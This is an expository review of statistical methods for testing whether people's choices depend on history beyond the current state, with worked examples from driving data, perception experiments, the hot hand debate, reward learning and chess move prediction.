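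However, the newer version needs a lot of data. In 500-step simulations of a second model, it detected 61 per cent of the time that order one was not enough, and only 16 per cent of the time that order two was not enough. In a third model, where the past affected how much the next value varied, it detected that order one was not enough in 37 per cent of simulations, even with 1,000 steps.

Testing one order after another can also go past the true order, because a test at the 5 per cent level rejects the true order 5 per cent of the time, however much data there is. Ye and colleagues avoid this error by measuring how badly each order fails, adding a small constant, and dividing each result by the one for the order before. The ratio should drop towards zero at the true order and return to about one at higher orders, where both measurements are close to zero and the constant dominates. They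 choose the highest order with a ratio of no more than 0.5, which they call a rule of thumb. For the diabetes data, the ratios were 0.50, 0.30, 0.80 and 0.94 at orders one to four, which gives order two.

They compared their method with the 2020 procedure on simulated processes of order two. With three variables in the state, as in the diabetes data, both methods chose the correct order at least 98 per cent of the time in one of their models. With six variables and twelve sequences of 450 steps, their method was correct 98 per cent of the time, whereas the 2020 procedure chose order four in 99 per cent of simulations.

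Both forward-backward tests miss some forms of memory because they average over all values of the present. Suppose the product of the two errors averages +0.1 when Ines's fridge is fuller than usual and −0.1 when it is emptier. If each happens half the time, the overall average is zero, even though last night matters every evening. Trying other frequencies will often reveal the dependence, but for some processes all the averages are zero.

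Giving different weights to different values of the present solves this problem. If evenings with a fuller fridge are weighted by +1 and the others by −1, the average in this example becomes 0.1. *Identification of Impulse Response Functions for Nonlinear Dynamic Models* (2025) states the general condition that, in a Markovian process, the covariance between past and future, given the present, must average zero under any weighting of the present. Zhou and colleagues describe a test of this kind, but it takes longer to compute than their main test and detected less memory in numerical comparisons. Ye and colleagues square the discrepancies before averaging them, so that positive and negative ones cannot cancel.

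Testing is simpler for *Gaussian* processes, in which the values at any set of times follow a joint normal distribution. Naepels and Panaretos (2026), in *Inference for Functional Data under Markov Constraints*, base their test on the fact that such a process is Markovian only if the correlation between two times equals the product of their correlations with any time in between. In the fridge example without memory, the correlation across two evenings is 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625. With memory it is 0.65, and the difference is the 0.0875 found earlier. The test is for continuous curves, and the computation it requires grows in proportion to the number of measurement times, rather than with the cube of that number as in standard methods. It also allows the process to change over time, but its theory covers only Gaussian processes.

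### Human and automated drivers

In *Assessing Markov Property in Driving Behaviors*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) applied the test by Zhou and colleagues to cars following other cars. They defined the state as the speed of the car in front, the speed of the following car and the distance between them. They tested each recording separately and took its Markov order to be the lowest order that the test did not reject.

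The first dataset came from sensors on self-driving cars operated by the ride-hailing company Lyft and contained 21 recordings of automated cars and 134 of human drivers. The second came from an experiment in which the CATS Lab, a university transport laboratory, ran five cars in a line on public roads in Florida. The lead driver regularly sped up and slowed down, the next two cars used adaptive cruise control, which adjusts speed to the car ahead, and people drove the last two as usual. Li and colleagues divided these drives into two-minute segments, 54 automated and 61 human.

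| Dataset | Following driver | Average length | Markovian at 1% level | Markovian at 5% level | Mean order at 1% level | Mean order at 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyft | Automated | 78 s | 81% | 71% | 1.48 | 1.81 |
| Lyft | Human | 97 s | 67% | 60% | 1.49 | 2.11 |
| CATS Lab | Automated | 120 s | 54% | 33% | 1.74 | 2.63 |
| CATS Lab | Human | 120 s | 31% | 25% | 3.18 | 4.13 |

The automated cars were more often Markovian in both datasets. The mean orders differed significantly in the CATS Lab data (p = 0.006 at the 1 per cent level and 0.012 at the 5 per cent level) but not in the Lyft data (p = 0.96 and 0.57). The paper does not report a test of the difference in Markovian shares. A standard comparison of the shares at the 1 per cent level gives a p-value of about 0.2 for Lyft and 0.01 for the CATS Lab.

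Even the second result is weaker than it appears, because these calculations treat the 61 human segments as independent when they seem to come from only two following cars. If one of the drivers had an unusual style, it would affect many segments. The Lyft recordings cover more varied traffic, but the human ones are longer on average, so the test has a better chance of detecting memory in them. This could explain part of the gap between 67 and 81 per cent.

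"Markovian" in the table means only that the test did not reject order one. The recordings have about 80 to 120 one-second steps, while the shortest series in the main simulations by Zhou and colleagues had 500, and even then the test often missed real memory. (Li and colleagues write that they resampled the data to 10 Hz, giving one-second intervals, which is contradictory. They report the orders in seconds, so one-second steps seem more likely. If the steps were tenths of a second, the recordings would be long enough for the test, but order one would mean a memory of only a tenth of a second.)

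Li and colleagues conclude that human drivers use more information from the past than automated cars do. But at the 1 per cent level, the test also rejected the Markov property for 19 per cent of the automated recordings in one dataset and 46 per cent in the other. If the cars were Markovian and the test worked as intended, only about 1 per cent should have failed. An automated controller may have some memory, for example because it smooths its sensor readings, but the state also omits the acceleration of the car in front. If that car is travelling at 15 metres per second and was travelling at 16 a second ago, it is braking and will probably be slower still in a second's time. Its earlier speed therefore helps to predict the next state even if neither driver remembers anything, which would make human drivers fail the test too.

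The results also varied with the traffic. In the CATS Lab data, 62 per cent of automated segments were Markovian at the 1 per cent level when the car in front kept speeding up and slowing down, compared with 33 per cent when it was cruising. For human drivers, the shares were 32 and 30 per cent. Li and colleagues suggest that changing traffic makes drivers rely more on the immediate situation, but this explanation fits the automated cars less well, unless the cruise control worked differently in the two conditions.

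### Testing the person's choices

All these tests examine what predicts the next state, so a rejection may reflect history dependence in the environment rather than in the person. Li and colleagues predict the next state from the current state alone, so their test doesn't separate the two. Shi and colleagues also include the current action, so their test concerns the environment.

*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) illustrates the difference with a walker on a line who chooses left or right at random at the start and keeps going that way until reaching one end. The walker's position and latest step fully determine the next position, so the environment is Markovian. The policy is non-Markovian because predicting the walker's direction requires the previous position as well as the current one. An analyst who used positions alone, as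 Li and colleagues used speeds and distances, would reject the Markov property without learning that the walker's policy was responsible.

To test the policy, the analyst can ask whether the *action* is independent of the history once the current state is known. The forward-backward method then becomes

average of {1(Aₜ = a) − π(a | Sₜ)} × {exp(iν·Xₜ₋₁) − ψ(ν | Sₜ)}

Here 1(Aₜ = a) equals 1 if the person took action a and 0 otherwise, and π is the estimated probability of that action in the current state. The backward predictor ψ now uses only the current state, because the analyst is testing the current action. If the policy is Markovian, the average is zero as long as either predictor is accurate, for the same reason as before. Both predictors should also include the time step if the policy may depend on it. For a continuous action such as acceleration, a wave replaces the indicator 1(Aₜ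 = a).

Ines's 200 evenings with a stocked fridge provide a simple check. She cooked on 55 per cent of them, and on 50 per cent she had cooked the night before. With cooking coded as 1 and a takeaway as 0, we subtract 0.55 from tonight's choice and 0.5 from last night's, then multiply the two results for each evening. The average product is 0.075, about 4.3 standard errors from zero. The square of 4.3 is about 18, close to the G of 18.5 from the count-based test.

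Researchers who train robots on human demonstrations have a practical reason to run such a test. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) defines a Markovian demonstrator in the same way and describes human demonstrators as "inevitably non-Markovian", because they draw on earlier observations and unrecorded information even when they try not to. The paper states this without measuring it in that passage.

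A test of the policy still depends on what the state contains. A driver who brakes on seeing the brake lights ahead is responding to the present. But if the record contains only speeds and distance, the earlier speeds will help predict the braking, and the driver will seem to have a memory. An analyst could estimate the front car's acceleration from its speeds in the driving data, add it to the state, and then test whether the follower's acceleration still depends on the past.

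## What can be mistaken for history dependence, or hide it?

Things other than unrecorded brake lights can also make people seem to respond to their past when they do not, and some features of the data can hide a real response.

### Pooling people who differ

Suppose a researcher records many people choosing repeatedly between A and B. Half of them choose A with probability 0.9 every time, the other half choose it with probability 0.1, and nobody's choice depends on earlier ones. If the researcher puts everyone's choices into one table, the probability of A after A is

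(0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.5 = 0.82

and the probability of A after B is 0.18. The last choice is informative because it shows which kind of person is choosing. In the pooled table it provides 0.32 bits per choice, almost five times as much as last night's dinner provides in Ines's diary, although nobody has any memory.

Economists face this problem with employment records. People who have been unemployed are more likely to be unemployed again, and Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, distinguishes two possible explanations. One is true state dependence, where unemployment changes people's later prospects or preferences, and the other is spurious state dependence, where people differ in lasting, unmeasured ways and a spell of unemployment is only a sign that they were already at risk. (The "state" is past employment, so true state dependence is a kind of history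 dependence.) If unemployment itself does damage, a short-term jobs programme could reduce unemployment for years, but if people merely differ, its effect will end with the programme.

The remedy is to analyse each person separately, or at least give each person their own intercept in a regression on past choices. A single intercept for everyone leaves the differences between people in the error term. The error term is then correlated with past choices, so the regression overestimates their effect. After allowing for such differences, Heckman found that past work had an important effect on the employment of married women beyond their childbearing years, but only a weak effect on younger women. Estimates that handled the differences badly greatly exaggerated the effect.

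His results also suggested that the unmeasured differences fade over time, which a fixed intercept cannot capture. Such details can change a study's conclusions. *Classification error in dynamic discrete choice models* describes a 1999 analysis by Hyslop in which lasting differences between women became much less important once he let random influences on their employment persist over time. A fairly small number of errors in the recorded employment status was enough to overturn Hyslop's conclusions.

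Pooling data across people can also hide memory. Suppose half the people repeat their last choice with probability 0.7 and the other half with probability 0.3. Each person's last choice provides 0.12 bits of information about the next one, but in the pooled data people repeat their last choice half the time, so it provides none. The dependence appears only when the analysis includes the last two choices. Someone who has just repeated a choice is probably from the first group, so the pooled probability of repeating is 0.58 after a repeat and 0.42 after a switch. An analyst who saw only the pooled data would wrongly conclude that each person's next choice depends on their last two choices rather than only the last one.

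### Hidden states and drifting attention

The same person can also differ from one period to the next. Suppose someone judges whether a faint light is on the left or the right. When attentive, they are correct 95 per cent of the time, and when inattentive, they guess. They spend half their time in each state, with a 2 per cent chance of switching after each trial. Each answer depends only on the light and their current attention. But if attention is not recorded, their accuracy will seem to depend on their earlier answers. They are correct 79 per cent of the time after a correct answer and 55 per cent after a mistake. They are also 11 percentage points more likely to be correct if they were correct 20 trials ago than if they were wrong.

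No fixed number of past answers fully replaces the missing variable. Shi illustrates this with a simulated game in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and the player can listen for it, but mishears 15 per cent of the time. However often the player listens, the tiger's location is never certain, so older sounds always add a little information. With at least 100 simulated sequences, the forward-backward test rejected every Markov order from one to seven almost every time. Once the state included the tiger's location, the test rejected the Markov property at about the low rate expected when the property holds.

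In experiments on perception, researchers now often estimate the hidden periods from the choices themselves. A *hidden Markov model* assumes that the subject is always in one of a few hidden states, each with its own rule for choosing, and that the chance of switching to another state depends only on the current state. *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making* describes a version in which each rule is a regression on the stimulus and other influences, such as recent choices and rewards. The analyst can therefore check whether recent choices still help predict the current choice once the model allows for switching.

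Fitting these models to choices by mice and people suggests that mistakes on easy trials depend on which strategy the subject is using, and that each strategy lasts for tens to hundreds of trials. Mice had one engaged strategy, in which they relied heavily on the stimulus, and several biased ones, in which they made frequent errors. Mistakes would then come in clusters, whereas researchers had usually explained them as occasional lapses that were equally likely at any moment. One mistake would therefore help to predict the next, even if the animal had forgotten it.

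It is harder to show that the hidden states are real. *Diurnal rhythms of choice* reports that two different models found similar periods in every rat tested and predicted the rats' choices about equally well. But both models assume sudden switches between a few states, so their agreement does not rule out gradual change. The evidence is more convincing when a measurement other than the choices identifies the same periods. *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements* links performance states to an animal's arousal and spontaneous movements, which an experimenter can measure and include in the model's state.

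Choices alone cannot always distinguish a hidden state from memory. Someone who repeats their last choice with probability 0.9 produces the same statistical pattern of choices as someone with no memory who alternates between periods of always choosing A and always choosing B, with probability 0.1 of switching after each trial. A hidden Markov model fits both equally well, so a good fit does not rule out memory.

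Gupta and Brody (2022, *Limitations of a proposed correction for slow drifts in decision criterion*) point out that gradual, random drift in how much evidence a person needs before choosing one side can also look like a systematic response to earlier trials. Comparing the choices just after a given choice with those just before it can remove slow drift, which affects both about equally, but it can also remove real history dependence. If someone repeats their last choice with probability 0.7, the chance of A is 0.7 both just after and just before an A, so the difference is zero even though each choice depends on the last. Gupta and Brody found that a popular correction for drift fails for many of the ways people might update their choices, whereas a method that models the drift and the updating together can recover both.

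Fatigue and practice can have the same effect as pooling. If someone chooses A with probability 0.9 in the first half of a long session and 0.1 in the second half because they are tired, a table for the whole session again shows A chosen with probability 0.82 after A and 0.18 after B. Adding the trial number to the state solves this, but it can remove part of a real history effect. A person who gradually learns from their own wins that A pays better is responding to history, and the trial number will partly stand in for what they have learned.

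### Records that are too coarse or too fine

Grouping different situations into one state can make a policy appear to depend on history, just as it can for an environment. Suppose "stocked" covers both full and half-full fridges, and Ines cooks with probability 0.8 when the fridge is full and 0.4 when it is half full. Suppose also that, because cooking uses up food, 25 per cent of stocked fridges are full on the evening after she cooks, compared with 75 per cent after a takeaway. She will then cook on 50 per cent of stocked evenings after cooking and 70 per cent after a takeaway. Her choice depends only on how much food is left, though she appears to want a change from the night before. Recording full and half-full fridges as separate states would remove the difference.

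Longer gaps between records can also make history dependence harder to detect. If Ines repeats last night's choice with probability 0.7 but keeps her diary only every other evening, consecutive entries will match 58 per cent of the time. The information per entry falls from 0.12 to 0.02 bits, so the analyst needs about six times as many entries to detect the dependence.

Recording too often can make independent decisions look dependent on earlier ones. Suppose someone chooses between two buttons at random once a second and holds the button down until the next decision. In a record with ten entries a second, 95 per cent of entries match the one before, even though the decisions are independent. Analysts can avoid this by using one entry per decision, if they can tell when each person decides.

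### Heads after heads

Analysing each person separately solves the pooling problem but introduces another bias when the records are short. Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy*, explain this bias with three flips of a fair coin. For each possible sequence, they calculate the share of flips immediately after a head that are also heads.

| Sequence | Flips after a head | Heads among them | Share |
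|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 0 | – |
| TTH | 0 | 0 | – |
| THT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HTT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| THH | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| HTH | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HHT | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| HHH | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The six sequences with a share are equally likely, and their average share is 5/12, not 1/2, even though the coin has no memory. Of the eight flips that follow a head, four are heads, as expected. The average is lower because it gives each sequence equal weight. HHH has two flips after a head, both of them heads, but it counts no more than each sequence with a share of zero, which has only one flip after a head.

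Miller and Sanjurjo prove that the average share of successes after a streak of successes is too low for every sequence of independent trials with a fixed chance of success, apart from some trivial cases. The bias usually shrinks as the sequence gets longer and grows with the length of the streak. In 100 flips of a fair coin, the expected share of heads after five heads in a row is only 0.35. The difference between the share of heads after one head and the share after one tail has a bias of −1/(n − 1), where n is the number of flips. This is about −1 percentage point for 100 flips and −11 points for ten. Giving each person their own intercept in a regression on a short record causes a related bias.

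This bias affected one of the best-known findings in the psychology of judgement. In 1985, Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky had 26 college basketball players take up to 100 shots each from a distance at which they were expected to score about half the time. The players scored on 49 per cent of shots after three or more straight hits and 45 per cent after three or more straight misses, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers concluded that the "hot hand", the belief that players score more often after a run of hits, was an illusion. But because of the bias, a player with a constant 50 per cent chance of scoring would be expected to do 8 percentage points worse after three hits than after three misses.

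When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected for each player's hit rate and number of shots, the average difference rose from 3 to 13 percentage points (standard error 4.7). It was positive for 19 of the 25 players who had both kinds of streak. A permutation test gave similar results. It shuffles each player's own hits and misses, so the shuffled sequences have the same bias as the real one. In a later experiment with only 40 shots per player, the correction changed the difference from −2 points to about +18.

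The 1985 evidence against the hot hand therefore no longer stands, but the size of the effect is disputed. Ritzwoller and Romano (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*, reanalysed the same shots and found only one player whose record consistently departed from chance after they corrected for the number of players tested. He missed 15 out of 18 shots and then made 16 in a row. Without him, only one of their eight tests of the whole group remained significant at the 5 per cent level, though that test makes the comparison at the centre of the debate, between shots after three hits and shots after three misses.

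Even a real hot hand need not mean that one hit causes the next. A player may have good and bad spells, which would be another hidden state. In actual games, a missing variable can instead make players seem less likely to score after a hit. Gilovich and colleagues found that professional players scored less often after consecutive hits, but this effect disappeared in later studies that partly controlled for defensive pressure and shot position.

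### When a test finds nothing

A test that fails to reject the Markov property may simply have too little data. For choices split evenly between two options, Ritzwoller and Romano derive an approximate formula for the total number of choices needed:

N = [(z₁ + z₂) / (2ζε)]²

Here ζ is the share of people whose choices depend on the previous one, and ε is how far the probability of repeating it differs from 0.5 for those people. z₁ and z₂ come from the normal distribution and add up to about 2.49 for a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the dependence. If one person repeats their last choice 55 per cent of the time, the analyst needs about 620 choices from that person. With 100 choices, the chance of detecting the dependence is about 26 per cent.

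Ritzwoller and Romano suggest that, at most, half of basketball players might be streaky, with their chance of scoring shifting by 3.8 percentage points after a streak. That shift is half the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of professional players' shooting percentages. Detecting it would take about 4,300 shots if it followed a single hit or miss, and about 17,000 if it followed only three hits or misses in a row, but the 1985 experiment had 2,515. Ritzwoller and Romano's argument depends on a player's form varying less than ability varies between players. If the true difference between shooting after three hits and after three misses were the 13 percentage points that Miller and Sanjurjo estimate, then by the same approximation the experiment would have had about a 95 per cent chance of detecting it.

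The choice of test also affects power. Miller and Sanjurjo note that a single hit is only a weak sign that a player is in form, so a test based on the last shot alone underestimates how much form matters. In the attention example, accuracy differs by 45 points between attentive and inattentive periods, but by only 24 points between answers that follow a correct answer and those that follow an error.

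When a test finds no significant history dependence, the analyst can also report how much dependence the data cannot rule out. Suppose someone makes 100 choices and picks A exactly half the time, whether the previous choice was A or B. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the two rates still runs from about −20 to +20 percentage points, so this evidence does not justify calling the person Markovian.

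Running many tests makes false alarms more likely. If 26 people have no memory and the analyst tests each at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 74 per cent. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests lowers it to 0.0019. The streakiest player in the 1985 data, with a p-value of 0.0001, is still significant at that level. But this correction makes it even harder to detect a modest effect in any one person, so it helps to test the group as a whole too.

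### A checking procedure

An analyst who has records of several people's choices can check for these errors as follows.

1. Choose the state, the time step and the features of the history before looking at the results. Estimate the dependence separately for each person, and report the spread of the estimates as well as their average, so that repeaters and switchers do not cancel out.

2. Create simulated players with no memory. Each one copies a real person's probability of each action in each state, allowing for changes over time, and makes the same number of choices in the same environment. Put their records through the whole analysis, including any search for the best lag, and repeat this about 1,000 times. The real result is evidence of memory only if it exceeds nearly all the simulated ones. Shuffling a person's actions among visits to the same state is a simpler alternative if the actions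 do not affect later states. If they do, the analyst should shuffle only among visits that also led to the same next state.

3. Simulate players with the smallest amount of memory that would matter for the question at hand. If the analysis usually misses it, a negative result means little.

4. Add what the person could perceive to the state, along with any available measure of attention or fatigue, and see how much of the dependence remains. Then compare a hidden-state model that includes recent choices with one that does not.

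5. Test the predictions on whole sessions or long blocks that were not used for fitting. If the analyst holds out single trials at random, the model can pick up the person's attention from the trials on either side, and its predictions will look better than they would in a new session.

6. If possible, change the past at random. For example, a computer could sometimes make the choice for the participant. If the next choice in the same state depends on what the computer happened to pick, neither lasting differences between people nor a drift in attention can explain it.

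## Do people's choices depend on history when the full state is known?

If a computer picks every stimulus in an experiment at random, nothing in the environment connects one trial with the next. Any connection between a person's successive choices must then come from the person, not from an unrecorded feature of the environment. They may be responding to earlier trials, or their attention may be drifting. Chess is similarly useful outside the laboratory because its rules define what a complete description of the situation contains.

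### Judging dots and tones

In a typical perception experiment, people watch a cloud of dots and say which way most of them are moving. The state is the current display, and when trials are independent, the best answer depends only on that display. But people's answers also depend on their previous answers, a tendency psychologists call *choice-history bias*. Urai, de Gee and colleagues studied this bias in six datasets in *Choice history biases subsequent evidence accumulation* (2019).

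| Task | People | Trials per person |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of moving dots, answer at any time | 26 | 500 |
| Direction of moving dots, fixed viewing time | 32 | 1,782 |
| Which of two displays has more dots moving together | 27 | 2,500 |
| The same comparison at a constant difficulty | 62 | 5,700 |
| Detecting a faint visual pattern | 23 | 480–800 |
| Detecting a faint tone | 24 | 1,320–1,560 |

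Ninety-five people tended to repeat their last answer whether it had been right or wrong, and 30 tended to switch after both. Another 26 tended to repeat correct answers and switch after errors, while 42 tended to do the opposite. If nobody had a bias, chance would put about 48 people in each group. Adding earlier answers to the model improved the fit up to a lag of two to four trials, so the last answer alone was not a sufficient summary of the past.

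(The paper describes the stimuli as uncorrelated across trials, but its methods section reports that in the 32-person dataset the direction was more likely to repeat in some blocks and to alternate in others. The other five datasets provide the cleaner evidence.)

To find out how an earlier answer affects the next one, Urai and colleagues used the *drift diffusion model*. It represents a decision as a running tally of noisy evidence that moves until it hits one of two boundaries, one for each answer:

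change in tally = (s × v + b) × time + noise

Here s is +1 or −1 depending on the stimulus, v is the strength of the evidence, and b is a constant push towards one answer. An earlier choice could change b or the tally's starting point. Suppose the boundaries are at 0 and 1 and the tally normally starts at 0.5. Starting at 0.55 gives one answer the same lead of 0.05 in every decision, and noise gradually outweighs it. A push of 0.1 per second adds only 0.03 in a decision that takes 0.3 seconds, but 0.2 in one that takes two seconds. A shifted starting point therefore mainly biases fast answers, while a push biases slow ones too.

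People's slow answers were also biased, which only the models with a push could reproduce. The people whose last choice changed the push most also repeated themselves most, with a rank correlation of 0.55 in one analysis of the 32-person dataset. Some correlation is expected because the push and the repetition rate come from the same choices, but this is also true of shifts in the starting point, which showed no such relationship. The starting point still seems to play a small part. In five of the six datasets, the best model let history affect both, and the starting point usually moved slightly away from the previous answer.

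The size of the bias varies between tasks. In a detection task described in *Predictive Inference Alterations in Psychosis Proneness Show Task‐Dependent Signatures*, the previous response had a weight of 0.89 on the log odds of the next one, compared with 2.28 for whether the target was present. For judgements of whether one event caused another, *Choice- and trial-history effects on causality perception in Schizophrenia Spectrum Disorder* reports a weight for the previous response of 0.26 in healthy participants and 0.13 in people with the disorder.

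Analysing only the previous choice can understate how much the past matters. In *Opposite effects of choice history and evidence history resolve a paradox* (Bosch, Fritsche and colleagues, 2020), people compared dot displays and rated their confidence. They leaned towards their previous answer, especially if they had been confident or quick, but away from the answer that the previous *stimulus* had supported, especially if that stimulus had been clear. Because most answers were correct, the two influences usually opposed each other and partly cancelled out.

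The main rival explanation is again slow drift in how much evidence a person requires. *A Bayesian hierarchical model of trial-to-trial fluctuations in decision criterion* confirms this with simulations. Urai and colleagues also mention that attention might favour one answer for a while and then the other. But slow drift makes consecutive answers more alike, so it cannot explain why some people switch answers too often.

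### Does the bias help?

When trials are independent, a bias towards earlier answers can only lower accuracy. Outside the laboratory, however, what we see now usually resembles what we saw a moment ago, so people may be applying a rule in the laboratory that works well elsewhere. If so, we would expect them to change the rule when the environment changes.

Suppose the dots move in the same direction as on the previous trial 80 per cent of the time. An ideal observer who knows the previous direction adds ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, to the log odds of that direction. If the direction repeats 20 per cent of the time, the observer subtracts 1.39, and if it repeats half the time, the previous direction is irrelevant. In the first two cases, this rule raises the chance of a correct answer from 50 to 80 per cent on a trial where the dots move entirely at random.

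Braun, Urai and Donner (2018), in *Adaptive History Biases Result from Confidence-Weighted Accumulation of past Choices*, tested 22 people in these three environments without telling them whether their answers were right. The participants knew that the pattern would change between sessions, but not when. They changed both the strength and the direction of their bias to suit the environment. Slow drift would not reverse direction in this way. They adjusted more after answers that were correct or fast, which are signs of confidence. In the two patterned environments, the size of a person's adjustment predicted their accuracy about as well as their ability to see the motion did. In a separate experiment with six people, the button for each answer changed from trial to trial, and people's bias followed what they had reported seeing rather than the button they had pressed.

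Braun and Donner (2023), in *Adaptive biasing of action-selective cortical build-up activity by stimulus history*, repeated the comparison with 38 people who received feedback but did not know that the environments differed. People leaned strongly towards the previous direction when directions tended to repeat (t = 8.1) and, less clearly, away from it when they tended to alternate (t = −2.3). Those who adjusted more were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.49 after allowing for differences in how well they perceived motion. In brain recordings, the bias affected how quickly activity in the motor cortex built up during a decision but not its level beforehand, which is consistent with Urai and colleagues' account.

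In the patterned environments, the previous direction helps to predict the current one, so it belongs in the state, and someone who uses it could be Markovian in that larger state. In the unpatterned environment, people still leaned towards the previous direction (t = 4.2), although it did not help to predict the current one. Some of this bias may arise because they could not be sure which environment they were in, but Urai and colleagues found biases in experiments that had no patterned blocks.

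Other evidence also suggests that the bias is useful. *Effects of perceptual and decisional uncertainty on serial dependence in orientation perception* reports that people's judgements of a tilted pattern lean most towards earlier patterns when the current one is hard to see, which is when outside information helps most. Urai and colleagues make a similar argument about the push in their model. When displays vary in clarity, a slow decision is probably based on weak evidence, so it makes sense for prior expectations to count for more as time passes.

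### Tasks that require memory

The experiments so far measure whether people use history when they should mostly ignore it. Clarke, Friedrich and colleagues (2015), in *Human and Machine Learning in Non-Markovian Decision Making*, studied how well people make decisions that require using history.

In one task, ten people moved between eight pictures by clicking one of three discs under each picture, trying to reach a screen that read "Yeah!". The correct disc under the last picture led to that screen only if they had already visited a particular earlier picture. Otherwise, the same disc took them somewhere else. A complete state therefore includes both the current picture and whether they had made that visit. The participants learned the task in fewer than 50 attempts without being told the rule.

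Clarke and colleagues compared participants' progress with several learning models. One was a simulated network of spiking neurons that keeps a fading trace of recent decisions, so that a late reward can strengthen earlier choices. Another was a simple algorithm that adjusts its choices to raise the average reward. The benchmarks were three Bayesian learners, which make the best use of the available information under different assumptions about the task. The Bayesian learner that avoided pictures it had already seen in the current attempt gave the best balance of fit and simplicity, and it learned only slightly faster than people.

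This is good evidence that people can learn in a non-Markovian environment, but weaker evidence that their final choices depended on history. If the shortest route passes through each picture only once, a person can follow it by always making the same click on the same picture, so they would need memory to discover the route but not to follow it. A better test would compare people's clicks on the same picture when they have and haven't made the required visit.

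In the other task, 14 people learned whether each of ten pictures belonged to the left or right button. Feedback arrived after a random delay averaging three seconds, so a green or red bar might refer to the current picture or to an earlier one. People reached very high accuracy within 40 trials when feedback was immediate, but were still improving over 400 trials when it was delayed. They learned faster when they repeated the delayed version with new pictures.

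Most of this slowdown seems to come from the feedback itself, not from poor use of it. A Bayesian learner that had to infer the delays produced learning curves similar to people's with no parameters fitted to human data, and Clarke and colleagues conclude that people were roughly optimal. The spiking network had slightly smaller errors in the main experiment (a sum of squares of 84 compared with 92), but one of its parameters was fitted to the human data, and the two models score nearly the same after adjusting for complexity. Matching learning curves does not establish that people and the models used the past in the same way, because different rules for individual choices can produce the same average progress.

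### Learned value or repetition?

In reward-learning experiments, people choose repeatedly between options. The experimenter knows each option's chance of giving a reward, but the participants have to discover it, so much of their dependence on history is ordinary learning, like Ines's changing belief about the cook. This learning is difficult to separate from a tendency to repeat choices regardless of how they turned out.

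A common model gives each option a learned value Q and updates the value of the chosen option after each reward r:

new Q = Q + α(r − Q)

log odds of choosing A = β(Q_A − Q_B) + κc

The learning rate α determines how quickly values change, and β determines how strongly they guide choices. The last term accounts for repetition, with c equal to +1 if the previous choice was A and −1 if it was B.

Suppose someone has no tendency to repeat (κ = 0), with α = 0.2, β = 3, and values of 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B. They choose A. If they receive a reward of 1, A's value rises to 0.84 and they choose it again with probability 0.79. If they receive nothing, it falls to 0.64, but they still choose it again with probability 0.67, because the older rewards still count. Repeating an unrewarded choice is therefore not enough to show mere repetition. An analyst has to allow for the older rewards too, and if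 the model makes them fade too quickly, the repetition term will absorb what is left of them. (Collins's task largely avoids this problem, because its correct responses never changed.)

Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, use data to determine how past choices and rewards combine. A recurrent network carries a few numbers from each trial to the next and updates them using the latest choice and reward. These numbers summarize the past, so the network is Markovian in a larger state that includes them. If adding a fifth number does not improve predictions of new choices, four were probably enough for that person, or at least as many as the data can support.

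They fitted networks to people's choices in three tasks: 1,010 people chose among three options whose chances of paying out changed without warning, 918 chose among four options whose payouts drifted, and 1,961 made a first choice that led to one of two further choices. In all three tasks, networks with two to four units predicted choices better than every standard model with the same number of variables. Networks with 5 to 20 units predicted best, whereas one to four units were enough for the animals in the study, which did simpler tasks.

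The paper describes some of the improvements as "numerically modest". They also depended on other people's data. In the animal data, a network fitted to one subject alone needed 500 to 3,000 trials to beat the standard models, but each person made only 150 to 200 choices. Ji-An and colleagues therefore trained a large network on everyone's choices, labelled by person, and then trained a small network to reproduce the large network's predictions for one person at a time. The main comparison also mixed test trials in with the training trials, which is an easier test than predicting a new session. The results are strong evidence that standard models leave out something predictable, but 5 to 20 is a less certain estimate of how much of the past a person keeps track of.

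The networks also suggest that a single repetition term is too simple. In one monkey, the tendency to repeat an unrewarded choice depended on how strongly the animal already preferred that option. The value of an unrewarded option drifted towards the value of the alternative, not towards zero. In people, the outcome of a choice changed preferences for the unchosen options, and in the four-option task a reward for one option sometimes lowered the values of the others. Adding patterns like these to the standard models improved their predictions. A positive κ in a standard model may therefore partly reflect a mistake in how the model represents learning, so it is not a direct measure of habit.

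### Chess

A chess position is a complete state if it includes whose turn it is, which castling moves are still legal, whether a pawn can be captured *en passant* (a capture allowed only immediately after certain pawn moves), and the counts used for the draw rules. How the players reached the position then doesn't affect which moves are legal or where they lead. Online games provide millions of human decisions, so researchers can measure whether earlier moves help predict the next one.

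*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced Maia, a neural network trained to predict the chess moves people make rather than the best moves. Giving it the previous six moves by each player raised the share of moves it predicted correctly by about 3 percentage points, to a little over 50 per cent.

Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, made a similar comparison with a newer version, Maia-3, using 884,049 positions from fast games. They left out the first ten moves of each game, which players often know by heart, and moves made when time was running out. All the models also received both players' ratings.

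| Earlier positions in the input | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 54.0% |
| 7 | 55.4% |
| 31 | 55.4% |

The margin of error is 0.1 points, so the gain of 1.4 points is real, but it amounts to one or two more correct predictions per hundred moves. Comparing different models would overstate the effect of history. Allie, whose input is the whole sequence of moves in a game, correctly predicts 55.7 per cent of moves, while Maia-2, whose input is only the current position, predicts 52.0 per cent. But the small version of Maia-3 without history is 2 points more accurate than Maia-2, so much of that gap must come from the design of the models.

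Even the 1.4-point gain may not all come from history dependence. The version without history received the placement of the pieces but not the castling rights, the *en passant* option or the number of repetitions, and earlier positions reveal some of this missing information about the current state. These details rarely matter in a given position, so they probably do not explain the whole gain, but a fair test would include them in both versions.

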